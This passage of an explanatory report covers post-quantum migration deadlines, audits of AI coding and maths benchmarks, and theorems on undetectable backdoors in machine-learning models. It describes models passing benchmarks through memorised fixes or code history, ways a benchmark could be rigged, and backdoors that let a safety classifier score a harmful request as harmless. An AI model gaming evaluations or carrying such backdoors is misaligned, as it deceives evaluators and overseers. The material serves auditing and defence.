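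The software must also let somebody change the algorithm, a property engineers call cryptographic agility. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, advises agencies to name the algorithm in a settings file instead of building it into the program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies.

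Agility also creates risks. Two computers that support several algorithms have to agree on one, and an attacker who interferes with the negotiation may push them towards the weakest. Administrators therefore have to switch off the old algorithm as well as add a new one. In the Juniper case, the intruder needed to change only a stored constant, which suggests that easily edited settings are also a danger. A settings file that is easy for an administrator to edit is also easy for an intruder to edit, so it needs its own protection and regular checks.

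Using two algorithms together, as in the hybrid methods described earlier, gives the owner time to replace one that breaks. Vought permits hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Software can similarly combine the outputs of two independent random-number generators, so that an attacker has to predict both. A second algorithm helps only if somebody has confirmed that it runs. Juniper wrongly thought that a second generator was protecting its first.

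A fixed end date matters because manufacturers and customers otherwise wait for each other. Manufacturers don't want to build a replacement before anyone has ordered it, but customers can't order it until it exists. Missing the date must also have consequences. NIST postponed its deadline for signing with SHA-1 by three years, while website owners who ignored the browsers' deadline lost visitors.

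### The deadlines of 2030, 2031 and 2035

The United States is now attempting a much larger withdrawal, covering RSA, elliptic curves and the other public-key methods that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. President Trump signed an executive order on 22 June 2026, and Vought sent agencies instructions two days later.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2030 | Federal agencies support TLS 1.3 |
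| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive systems use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the older public-key methods |
| 31 December 2031 | The most sensitive systems use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Agencies finish migrating the remaining systems |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the older methods |

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that "deprecate" means owners may keep using a method if they assess the risk and accept it. "Disallow" means that NIST's rules prohibit the method for the stated purpose. Keys come before signatures in the schedule because eavesdroppers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later, whereas nobody can use a quantum computer to forge a signature until a capable one exists.

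NIST writes that the deadlines "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's estimate that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from a published standard to full use. The new standards date from August 2024, a little over six years before the deadline for the most sensitive systems and about eleven years before the deadline for the rest.

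Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit their plans. Vought told them to follow NIST's guide, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), but NIST didn't publish the final version until 27 October, so agencies that met the deadline had to work from the draft. The Vanguard USA reports that in October the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that they had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

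OMB estimated in 2024 that moving priority systems would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*. Some of this would pay for new equipment, because some older devices can't accept new algorithms. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, thinks the schedule is too slow and calls 2031 "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reports that Google has set a target of 2029.

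The plan is a clear improvement on the Dual EC recall. It begins with an inventory, requires cryptographic agility and sets dates. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that, under the executive order, federal contractors would also have to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030, and suppliers must accept reports of cryptographic flaws.

Confirmation is still the weakest step. Vought recommends scanners that detect which algorithms a machine offers on the network. These would catch a server that still uses RSA to agree on keys, but they would have missed Juniper's altered constant and the generator that never ran, because finding such faults requires someone to examine the code.

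The replacement algorithms may themselves need replacing. MeriTalk reports that after the lattice papers of November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre joined the independent review group in urging organisations to build systems that can change algorithms quickly. Vought's guidance lists one signature method, SLH-DSA, that doesn't depend on lattices. Its signatures are larger and slower to produce, so it is better as a backup than as a first choice.

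### Withdrawal on proof and withdrawal on suspicion

In its 2007 reply to Schneier, NIST treated the case against Dual EC as a suspicion, because nobody could show that anyone held the secret number. But NIST already had proof that the generator's output was biased, and Kelsey later conceded that this bias violated NIST's own requirements for generators. NIST could have withdrawn Dual EC for the bias alone, without accusing the NSA of anything. Kostyuk and Landau trace the failure to the approval process, when NIST looked for evidence that somebody had corrupted the generator and found none, but didn't consider whether corruption was possible.

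An approving body that waits for proof can err by keeping a compromised component. One that acts on suspicion can err by discarding a sound one. To compare the costs, let q be the chance that the component is compromised, C the cost of removing it, h the harm a compromised component does each year, and T the number of years until proof would arrive. Early removal costs C in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the component is sound, but if it is compromised, users suffer the harm for T years and then have to pay for removal anyway. Early removal is therefore cheaper when

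qhT > (1 − q)C.

In an invented example, q = 20%, C = $10 million, h = $8 million and T = 6, roughly the number of years from the 2007 warning to the 2013 leak. The left side is $9.6 million and the right side is $8 million, so the body should withdraw the component. The simpler rule in the previous section would have kept it, because that rule compares $9.6 million with the full $10 million and ignores that a compromised component will have to be withdrawn eventually.

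In practice, C often rises during the wait as more products adopt the component. C was close to zero for HAWK, which was withdrawn before anyone had deployed it. Proof may also never be found, and T for Dual EC might have been decades without the leaked documents.

The formula leaves out the risk that the replacement is worse. A company that rushed from elliptic curves to SIKE in 2021 would have replaced a method that still resists attacks by ordinary computers with one that researchers broke the next year using a single processor core. A hasty change can also introduce programming errors, as Juniper's redesign did in 2008. These risks are a good reason to keep the old algorithm running alongside the new one for a while, where the two can be combined.

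An approving body can also match its action to the strength of the evidence, using NIST's categories of deprecation and disallowance. Deprecation suits a suspected weakness because it warns users and discourages new products while letting existing ones continue, and the body can reverse it with little disruption if the suspicion is wrong. Disallowance suits a demonstrated attack. If NIST had deprecated Dual EC in 2007, most developers could have switched to one of the standard's three other generators, and RSA would have had difficulty defending its use of Dual EC as the default.

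The current migration to quantum-resistant cryptography also withdraws components before anyone has proven that they can be broken in practice. As Vought acknowledges, nobody is known to have a quantum computer that can break RSA, yet the government is prepared to spend billions of dollars on the assumption that somebody will. The case for acting early is strong because withdrawing an algorithm can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Dual EC presented the same problem in 2007, when withdrawing it would have cost a small fraction as much.

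## Auditing an AI benchmark

An AI benchmark becomes a standard through use and loses that status when developers stop reporting scores on it. In 2026 OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks on which it had reported its own models' scores. It then advised against using the first and withdrew its recommendation of the second.

### How SWE-bench became a standard

Each task in SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a real problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader is a set of the project's tests, which the model does not see. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass, and the others passed before and must still pass.

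The developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a program ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the program show a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each one. It dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. From the rest, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 tasks and called the result SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original, perhaps partly because the remaining tasks were easier.

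Developers soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores whenever they released a model. OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one sign of whether a model could act autonomously. SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, spread in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, put scores on a public dashboard, which it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

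Errors in either direction can affect safety decisions. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, so the developer may put the model in too low a risk category. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a customer may trust it with work it can't do.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a benchmark measures what people take it to measure can proceed as follows:

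1. Choose the sample. A random sample gives an estimate for the whole benchmark. If 30 of 100 random tasks are bad, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. Looking only at tasks that models fail turns up more faults per hour of work, but it can't give a rate for the whole and it misses tests that pass bad work.
2. Review the tasks blind. Several engineers read the instructions, the tests and the reference solution without seeing each other's labels or any model's result. The auditor mixes in some tasks that seem sound, to find out how often the engineers condemn a good one.
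3. Rerun the grader. It should fail the unrepaired code and pass the reference solution. It should also pass correct solutions that other people wrote differently, and fail incomplete ones.
4. Probe for contamination, by testing whether models remember the tasks or do worse on similar tasks they can't have seen.
5. Publish the label for every task, with the reason, so that others can dispute it and recalculate the scores.

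The third step matters because a reference solution that passes the tests proves very little when the same person wrote both. Some graders also have loopholes that let a model pass without doing the task.

The auditor should also record the harness, the software around the model, since it can change a score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of an easier version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for one of its models. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

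### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported.

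| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, a model has to add support for type hints to a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests call get_annotation, a function that the human developer happened to create. A fix that does the same job under another name fails before any tests run. Another task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that repaired three, so a model that fixes only the described bug still fails.

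The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected these tasks because a strong model had failed them, and bad tasks are more common among failures. The 82 bad tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. If, for example, an auditor checked a random 100 of those and found five bad ones, that would suggest about 18 in all 362. The estimate for the benchmark would then be 100 bad tasks out of 500, or 20%.

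Three reviewers had approved each of the 82 tasks in 2024, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. The reviewers may have missed the bad tests partly because GPT-4o failed two tasks in three at the time, so its failures gave almost no clue to which tests were bad. A model that scores 80.9% fails 19.1% of the tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, only 2.7 percentage points of that would be real failures.

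Later scores show that models can pass many of the flawed tasks. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, as reported by the company. If Anthropic ran the full set unchanged, the model failed only about 22 tasks and must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI had described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so either many of them were easier than the engineers thought or the model had some other source of information.

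### Two probes for contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the setting was added to Django, a toolkit for building websites, around version 4.1, a detail that apparently came from Django's release notes.

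To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, tests and reference fix, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. It could reword its prompts and supply the first words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

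All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the essential lines of a Django fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from an astronomy library word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, reproduced details of the description and the exact line the fix changed.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered or how many points it gained. The models may have learned the fixes from the public projects themselves rather than from a copy of the benchmark. A developer who removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would still leave the projects' fixes in. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024, when it released the benchmark.

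Another way to audit a benchmark is to compare a model's results on public and private tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon. Most of METR's tasks are private. When METR left out the public ones in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

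Almost all of that drop came from a group of five public tasks on AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of work and that a few tasks have too much influence on the result. Comparing scores therefore shows how much the public tasks affect the score, but not why. An auditor also needs questioning like OpenAI's, which can show what a model remembers, though not how much this raised its score.

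### SWE-bench Pro in July 2026

In February OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had presented the benchmark as much harder, with long tasks from a wider range of projects. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI had not yet audited the benchmark's tests.

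*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with help from a Claude model. The most common fault was tests that hardly checked the work, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had stressed. One task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests supply an email address every time. Another task's tests require a wrong answer. The number 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the tests fail any program that reports it as absent.

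OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July, describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter processed each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis.

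| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with lax tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Share broken in other ways | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score if no model can pass those others | 76.7% | 75.3% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation after four and a half months. It did not name a replacement.

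The 30% could be too high or too low. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how often they would have called a sound task broken. "Not broken" wasn't their most common label for any of the 286 tasks, which could mean that the filter was excellent or that people who expect faults tend to find them. The figure could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which lax tests don't produce, so it could have missed tasks with such tests. The LessWrong audit used a random sample and is probably a better guide to how common lax tests are, although it covered far fewer tasks and had much less human checking.

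### Scores above the ceiling

Lax tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them by making correct solutions fail. The engineers labeled about 180 tasks as having one of those other faults, so a model that failed those tasks and solved the rest would pass 551 of the 731, or about 75%. The best reported score, which R&D World attributes to Mythos 5, was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. That is at least 36 more than expected from the labels.

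The simplest explanation is that models can sometimes pass a broken task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space, while its hidden test requires two. A model that follows the instructions fails, but one that copies the style of nearby code might pass. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too strictly.

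The other possible explanations are less innocent: the model may reproduce the human fix from its training data, or find it during the test, because a project's files can include a record of later changes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June after finding that some models had copied solutions from this record. The Decoder doesn't connect that finding to Mythos 5, and a developer can prevent this copying by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified.

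The excess of 36 tasks is only a fifth of the 180, so lucky guesses and mistaken labels could account for it. But 36 is a minimum, since it assumes that the model passed every sound task. An auditor could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading the model's work on the 180 tasks. If a solution uses an odd function name that appears nowhere in the instructions or the old code, the model probably memorized the name or copied it from the code's later history. Running those tasks again without that history would show which. If engineers who have never seen the human fix can pass a task, its label is wrong.

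### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, according to R&D World, well behind Mythos 5 and also behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from discrediting the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, the combined coding score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's coding tool with Opus 4.8, at 73.

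There are still good reasons to believe the audit. The LessWrong post criticised the benchmark while OpenAI was still recommending it, and Artificial Analysis dropped it about three weeks before OpenAI did. OpenAI also published evidence in February that its own model had seen answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who claims to have audited all of SWE-bench Pro, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's comparable figures, leaving out lax tests, are close to the top of that range, at 23.3% and 24.7%. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

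None of this is an independent repeat of OpenAI's work. A repeat would need the label for each task, so that other engineers could check a random selection. OpenAI released all its annotations in 2024, and the LessWrong author also published full results, but the two 2026 reports give only totals and selected examples.

The benchmark's creators could also have contributed a great deal, because they know why they chose each task. SWE-bench's creators worked with OpenAI on the 2024 revision. But the LessWrong commenter reported the faults in SWE-bench Pro to its public code repository and got no answer, and Deng and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's audit. They may have good objections to some of the labels. But a benchmark's creators have no duty to answer, and nobody can make them, so users had to decide whether to keep using SWE-bench Pro after hearing only one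 side.

OpenAI also recommended a replacement before checking it as thoroughly as the benchmark it was dropping. An audit of 100 tasks took one person about a day, and OpenAI could have commissioned one before February. Developers who followed its advice had to change benchmarks twice within five months, and their scores from the three periods can't be compared.

### Correcting a benchmark instead of dropping it

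The withdrawal steps described earlier assume that the component is beyond repair, but a benchmark's maintainers can sometimes fix it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model submits a short program that produces the answer, and the grader compares the program's output with the answer on file. If the answer on file is wrong, the grader marks every correct answer wrong.

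On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The notice, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, said that most of the flags were probably right and that corrected scores would follow once people had checked them. The new version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
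|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's announcement, the corrections raised scores but left the order of the models much the same. This is what one would expect from honest mistakes, which lower every strong model's score about equally. A customer who used FrontierMath to choose between two models was probably not misled, but someone who used it to judge whether AI could do research mathematics would have underestimated the models.

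Epoch AI handled this well by warning users a month before the new version was ready, keeping the old version available and recalculating the scores of a selection of earlier models. Most of the problems are private, so it could correct the answers without publishing them. SWE-bench lacks this protection because its tasks and fixes come from public code, so models would still have the fix memorized even if the maintainers rewrote an unfair test.

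METR's mistake was in its analysis, not its tasks. It assumes that the chance of a model completing a task which takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's software was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fit the results. It also applied a penalty for large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data justified.

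Because METR has few very long tasks, a flatter curve can greatly exaggerate a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The formula puts its horizon, where success falls to 50%, at eight hours if β is 1, and at 32 hours if the curve is flatter, with a β of 0.5. The real effect was much smaller, as removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR could recalculate them from results it already had.

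METR recorded the change in the public log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Seventeen days later it published an explanation, along with tests of its other assumptions. Several of those assumptions affected the results more than the mistake did. Equally reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and the choice of tasks could double or halve them. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May METR added a warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

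Users can tolerate a 20% correction if they know about it. An organisation that finds one mistake and then publishes its other doubts gives users a much better idea of how far to trust the next figure.

### OpenAI's undisclosed stake in FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.

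OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while Fortune (2025) puts earlier models below 2%. Readers who took FrontierMath for an independent test had no way of knowing that OpenAI owned the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had no way of knowing either, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI made the full terms public only after OpenAI had announced o3 and a contractor had complained online. It apologised and said that it should have been more open.

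The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke this promise, but access to the problems gives a developer an advantage even without training on them. It can run each experimental model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. It can also find errors in the answer key by checking the problems where its model disagrees with the key, while its competitors see only a lower score.

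To address this, Epoch AI decided to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. This is a sensible check, since a model that does much worse on those 50 than on the rest would show that its developer had exploited the solutions it had. However, Epoch AI was still assembling the set when it explained the arrangement, so the set wasn't available when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI still gets the questions, and its researchers could in principle solve some of them.

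The concealed facts here were about ownership and access, not the problems themselves. Similarly, NIST did not name the NSA as the designer of Dual EC in its 2006 standard. A benchmark's description should therefore state who paid for it, who owns it, who can see the questions and answers, and whether any of them can delay publication. Epoch AI now names OpenAI as the funder on its pages and states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

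### Accidental and planted flaws

The faults in these benchmarks look like accidents. OpenAI attributes those in SWE-bench Pro to how the tasks were collected. Reports, fixes and tests from open-source projects were meant for people who could ask each other questions, so they often don't make a self-contained exercise. FrontierMath's errors are the kind that experts make in very difficult mathematics, and METR's was a mistake in a statistical setting.

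None of the audits reports a planted flaw, but none was intended to find one. Starting from failed tasks would be a poor way to find one, because somebody who rigs a benchmark would want their own model to pass. They might write a test that accepts a particular incomplete solution, or record a wrong answer as correct and train their model to give it.

The second trick would leave evidence once someone corrected the benchmark. A model that solves a problem properly will not match a wrong answer in the key, and unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same large number. An auditor can therefore check which models matched the wrong answers that Epoch AI later corrected. A few matches would be unremarkable, since a model can make the same error as the problem's author. If one company's models matched dozens of the wrong answers and everyone else's matched almost none, that company would have to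 explain the difference.

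## Checking AI graders and safety classifiers for hidden behaviour

The graders that OpenAI audited were test suites, which an engineer can read line by line. Safety classifiers, and the graders that mark essays and conversations, are usually trained models, which are much harder to review. The specification of AES fills a few dozen pages, and its designers explained their choices. A trained model, by contrast, consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a program adjusted until the model's answers fitted its examples. Nobody chose the individual weights, so nobody can explain them. Known-answer tests don't help much either, because no document gives the right answer for every possible message.

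Auditors therefore learn what a model does mainly by testing it. Testing reveals little about how the model responds to an input that only one person knows, just as 3,000 random tests would miss the planted line of code.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own past customers. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a back door can be built so that no auditor can detect it.

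Their definition imagines an auditor who receives one model and has to say whether it came from honest or tampered training. The auditor's advantage is

|P(accuses a tampered model) − P(accuses an honest model)|,

where P means probability. Tossing a coin gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect test gives 1. The back door is undetectable if every test that runs in a practical time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n, roughly the length of the secret key, increases.

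The theorem covers every classifier when an auditor has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the outputs. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. Watching other people use the back door doesn't help anyone use it on a new input. Somebody who reads the weights might still notice something unusual in the model.

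When an auditor can see every weight and the training data, the 2022 theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. One theorem concerns layers built from cosines, called random Fourier features, and assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. The other concerns layers of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction. An efficient detector for either back door would also solve the corresponding mathematical problem.

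### Stronger theorems since 2022

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends full-access undetectability to language models. But the result assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, making them unreadable without changing their results. The obfuscation method is far too slow for practical use, and a certifier could refuse obfuscated models.

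Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a similar result for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, where the comparison is with a reference version that has random noise added to its weights. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12 against their tampered models. On the usual definition of advantage, a detector that flagged 56% of tampered models and 44% of clean ones would get the same score.

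Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) allows the auditor unlimited computing power. Its theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is random, fixed and smaller than the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the auditor's advantage in detecting a backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a ten-thousandfold reduction, that would be about 1%.

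The holder of this back door can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. In a safety classifier, a harmful request might then get the score of a harmless one. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor detect the back door, because honest models contain such pairs too. Nobody can find the pairs in an honest model in a practical time, but the person who tampered with the training can find them in the tampered one. Similarly, the secret number in Dual EC existed whether or not anyone knew it.

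Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 construction based on lattices, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key holder's. The back door is still undetectable, but it gives the key holder no real advantage.

| Work | Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
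| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Full | One random layer of cosines | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Full | One random layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Strong obfuscation is possible |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Full | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |
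| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full, with unlimited computing | Deep networks that meet three conditions | None |

A certifier who can only query a model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't honestly certify that it has no back door, whatever kind of model it is. Whether a certifier with full access could do so is less settled. No theorem in the table covers large language models trained in the ordinary way, as most model graders are. But nobody has proved that such models are safe to certify either, so the certifier would be relying on a gap in the theory.

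The theorems also don't show how common tampering is, and a careless saboteur may leave obvious traces. A certificate can truthfully list the tests a model passed and the kinds of tampering those tests would have found.

### Neutralising a model without finding the back door

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered whether the customer could remove a back door by training the model a little further. They prove that a supplier can rebuild any network, at a modest increase in size, so that further training of the usual kind leaves it unchanged. They therefore propose changing how the customer runs the model. Instead of giving the classifier h an input x once, the customer adds random noise to x many times and averages the outputs:

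h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where each t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a back door depends on a tiny, exact change to the input, the noise drowns the change out.

For outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed outputs for two inputs x and y differ by at most

(e√2/σ) × the distance between x and y.

This holds for any model, however maliciously it was built. Smoothing lowers accuracy, raising the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in the input and L measures how quickly the right answer changes as the input changes. This bound holds only if the right answer changes gradually and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. A customer who doubts these conditions can test the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

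For example, let d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, and suppose the original model has an average error of 0.05. Smoothing could triple the error to 0.15. In return, two inputs within about 0.03 of each other would get outputs no more than 0.25 apart, which protects the customer only against very small changes. But these are worst-case bounds, and earlier experiments suggest that smoothed networks can stay fairly accurate in practice.

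The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model. By the formula in the 2022 paper, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs, which few companies would do for every message a safety classifier checks. Estimating it to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 106,000.

The customer also needs to know roughly how large a change the back door uses. A saboteur who knows σ can design the back door to use larger changes. Smoothing suits images better than text, where a trigger may be a whole phrase and randomly changing words can alter the meaning.

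Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, go further and call smoothing ineffective against malicious back doors. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraud. The supplier might sell small changes that make the model accept a tax return, and smoothing could stop this if the changes were small enough. But the supplier might also have a secret list of favoured people and make the model accept every return resembling theirs. Smoothing would then give the same wrong answer, because it averages over similar returns.

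One proposed method is to query the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one and work out the answer from its outputs, without having to find out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 38, a checker can choose a random number, such as 61, and use the program to compute 47 + 61 = 8, 38 − 61 = 77, and then 8 + 77 = 85. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the most common answer from a hundred attempts with different random numbers is almost certainly correct.

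This works because addition relates the answers for different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results where the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. For linear functions, the number of queries doesn't grow with n, the number of input values, but the basic method can multiply errors by about 20n. They also show that no such method can work for every kind of data. Whether a message is harmful doesn't follow any known rule of this type, so their method can't yet protect a safety classifier.

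*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) studies a related game between an attacker and a defender in which the trigger is a randomly chosen input. If both have unlimited computing power, defending a model is exactly as hard as learning the task. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for families of functions that are rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can compute whatever a logic circuit can, so a general defence for them seems unlikely.

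### Tests on models with planted behaviour

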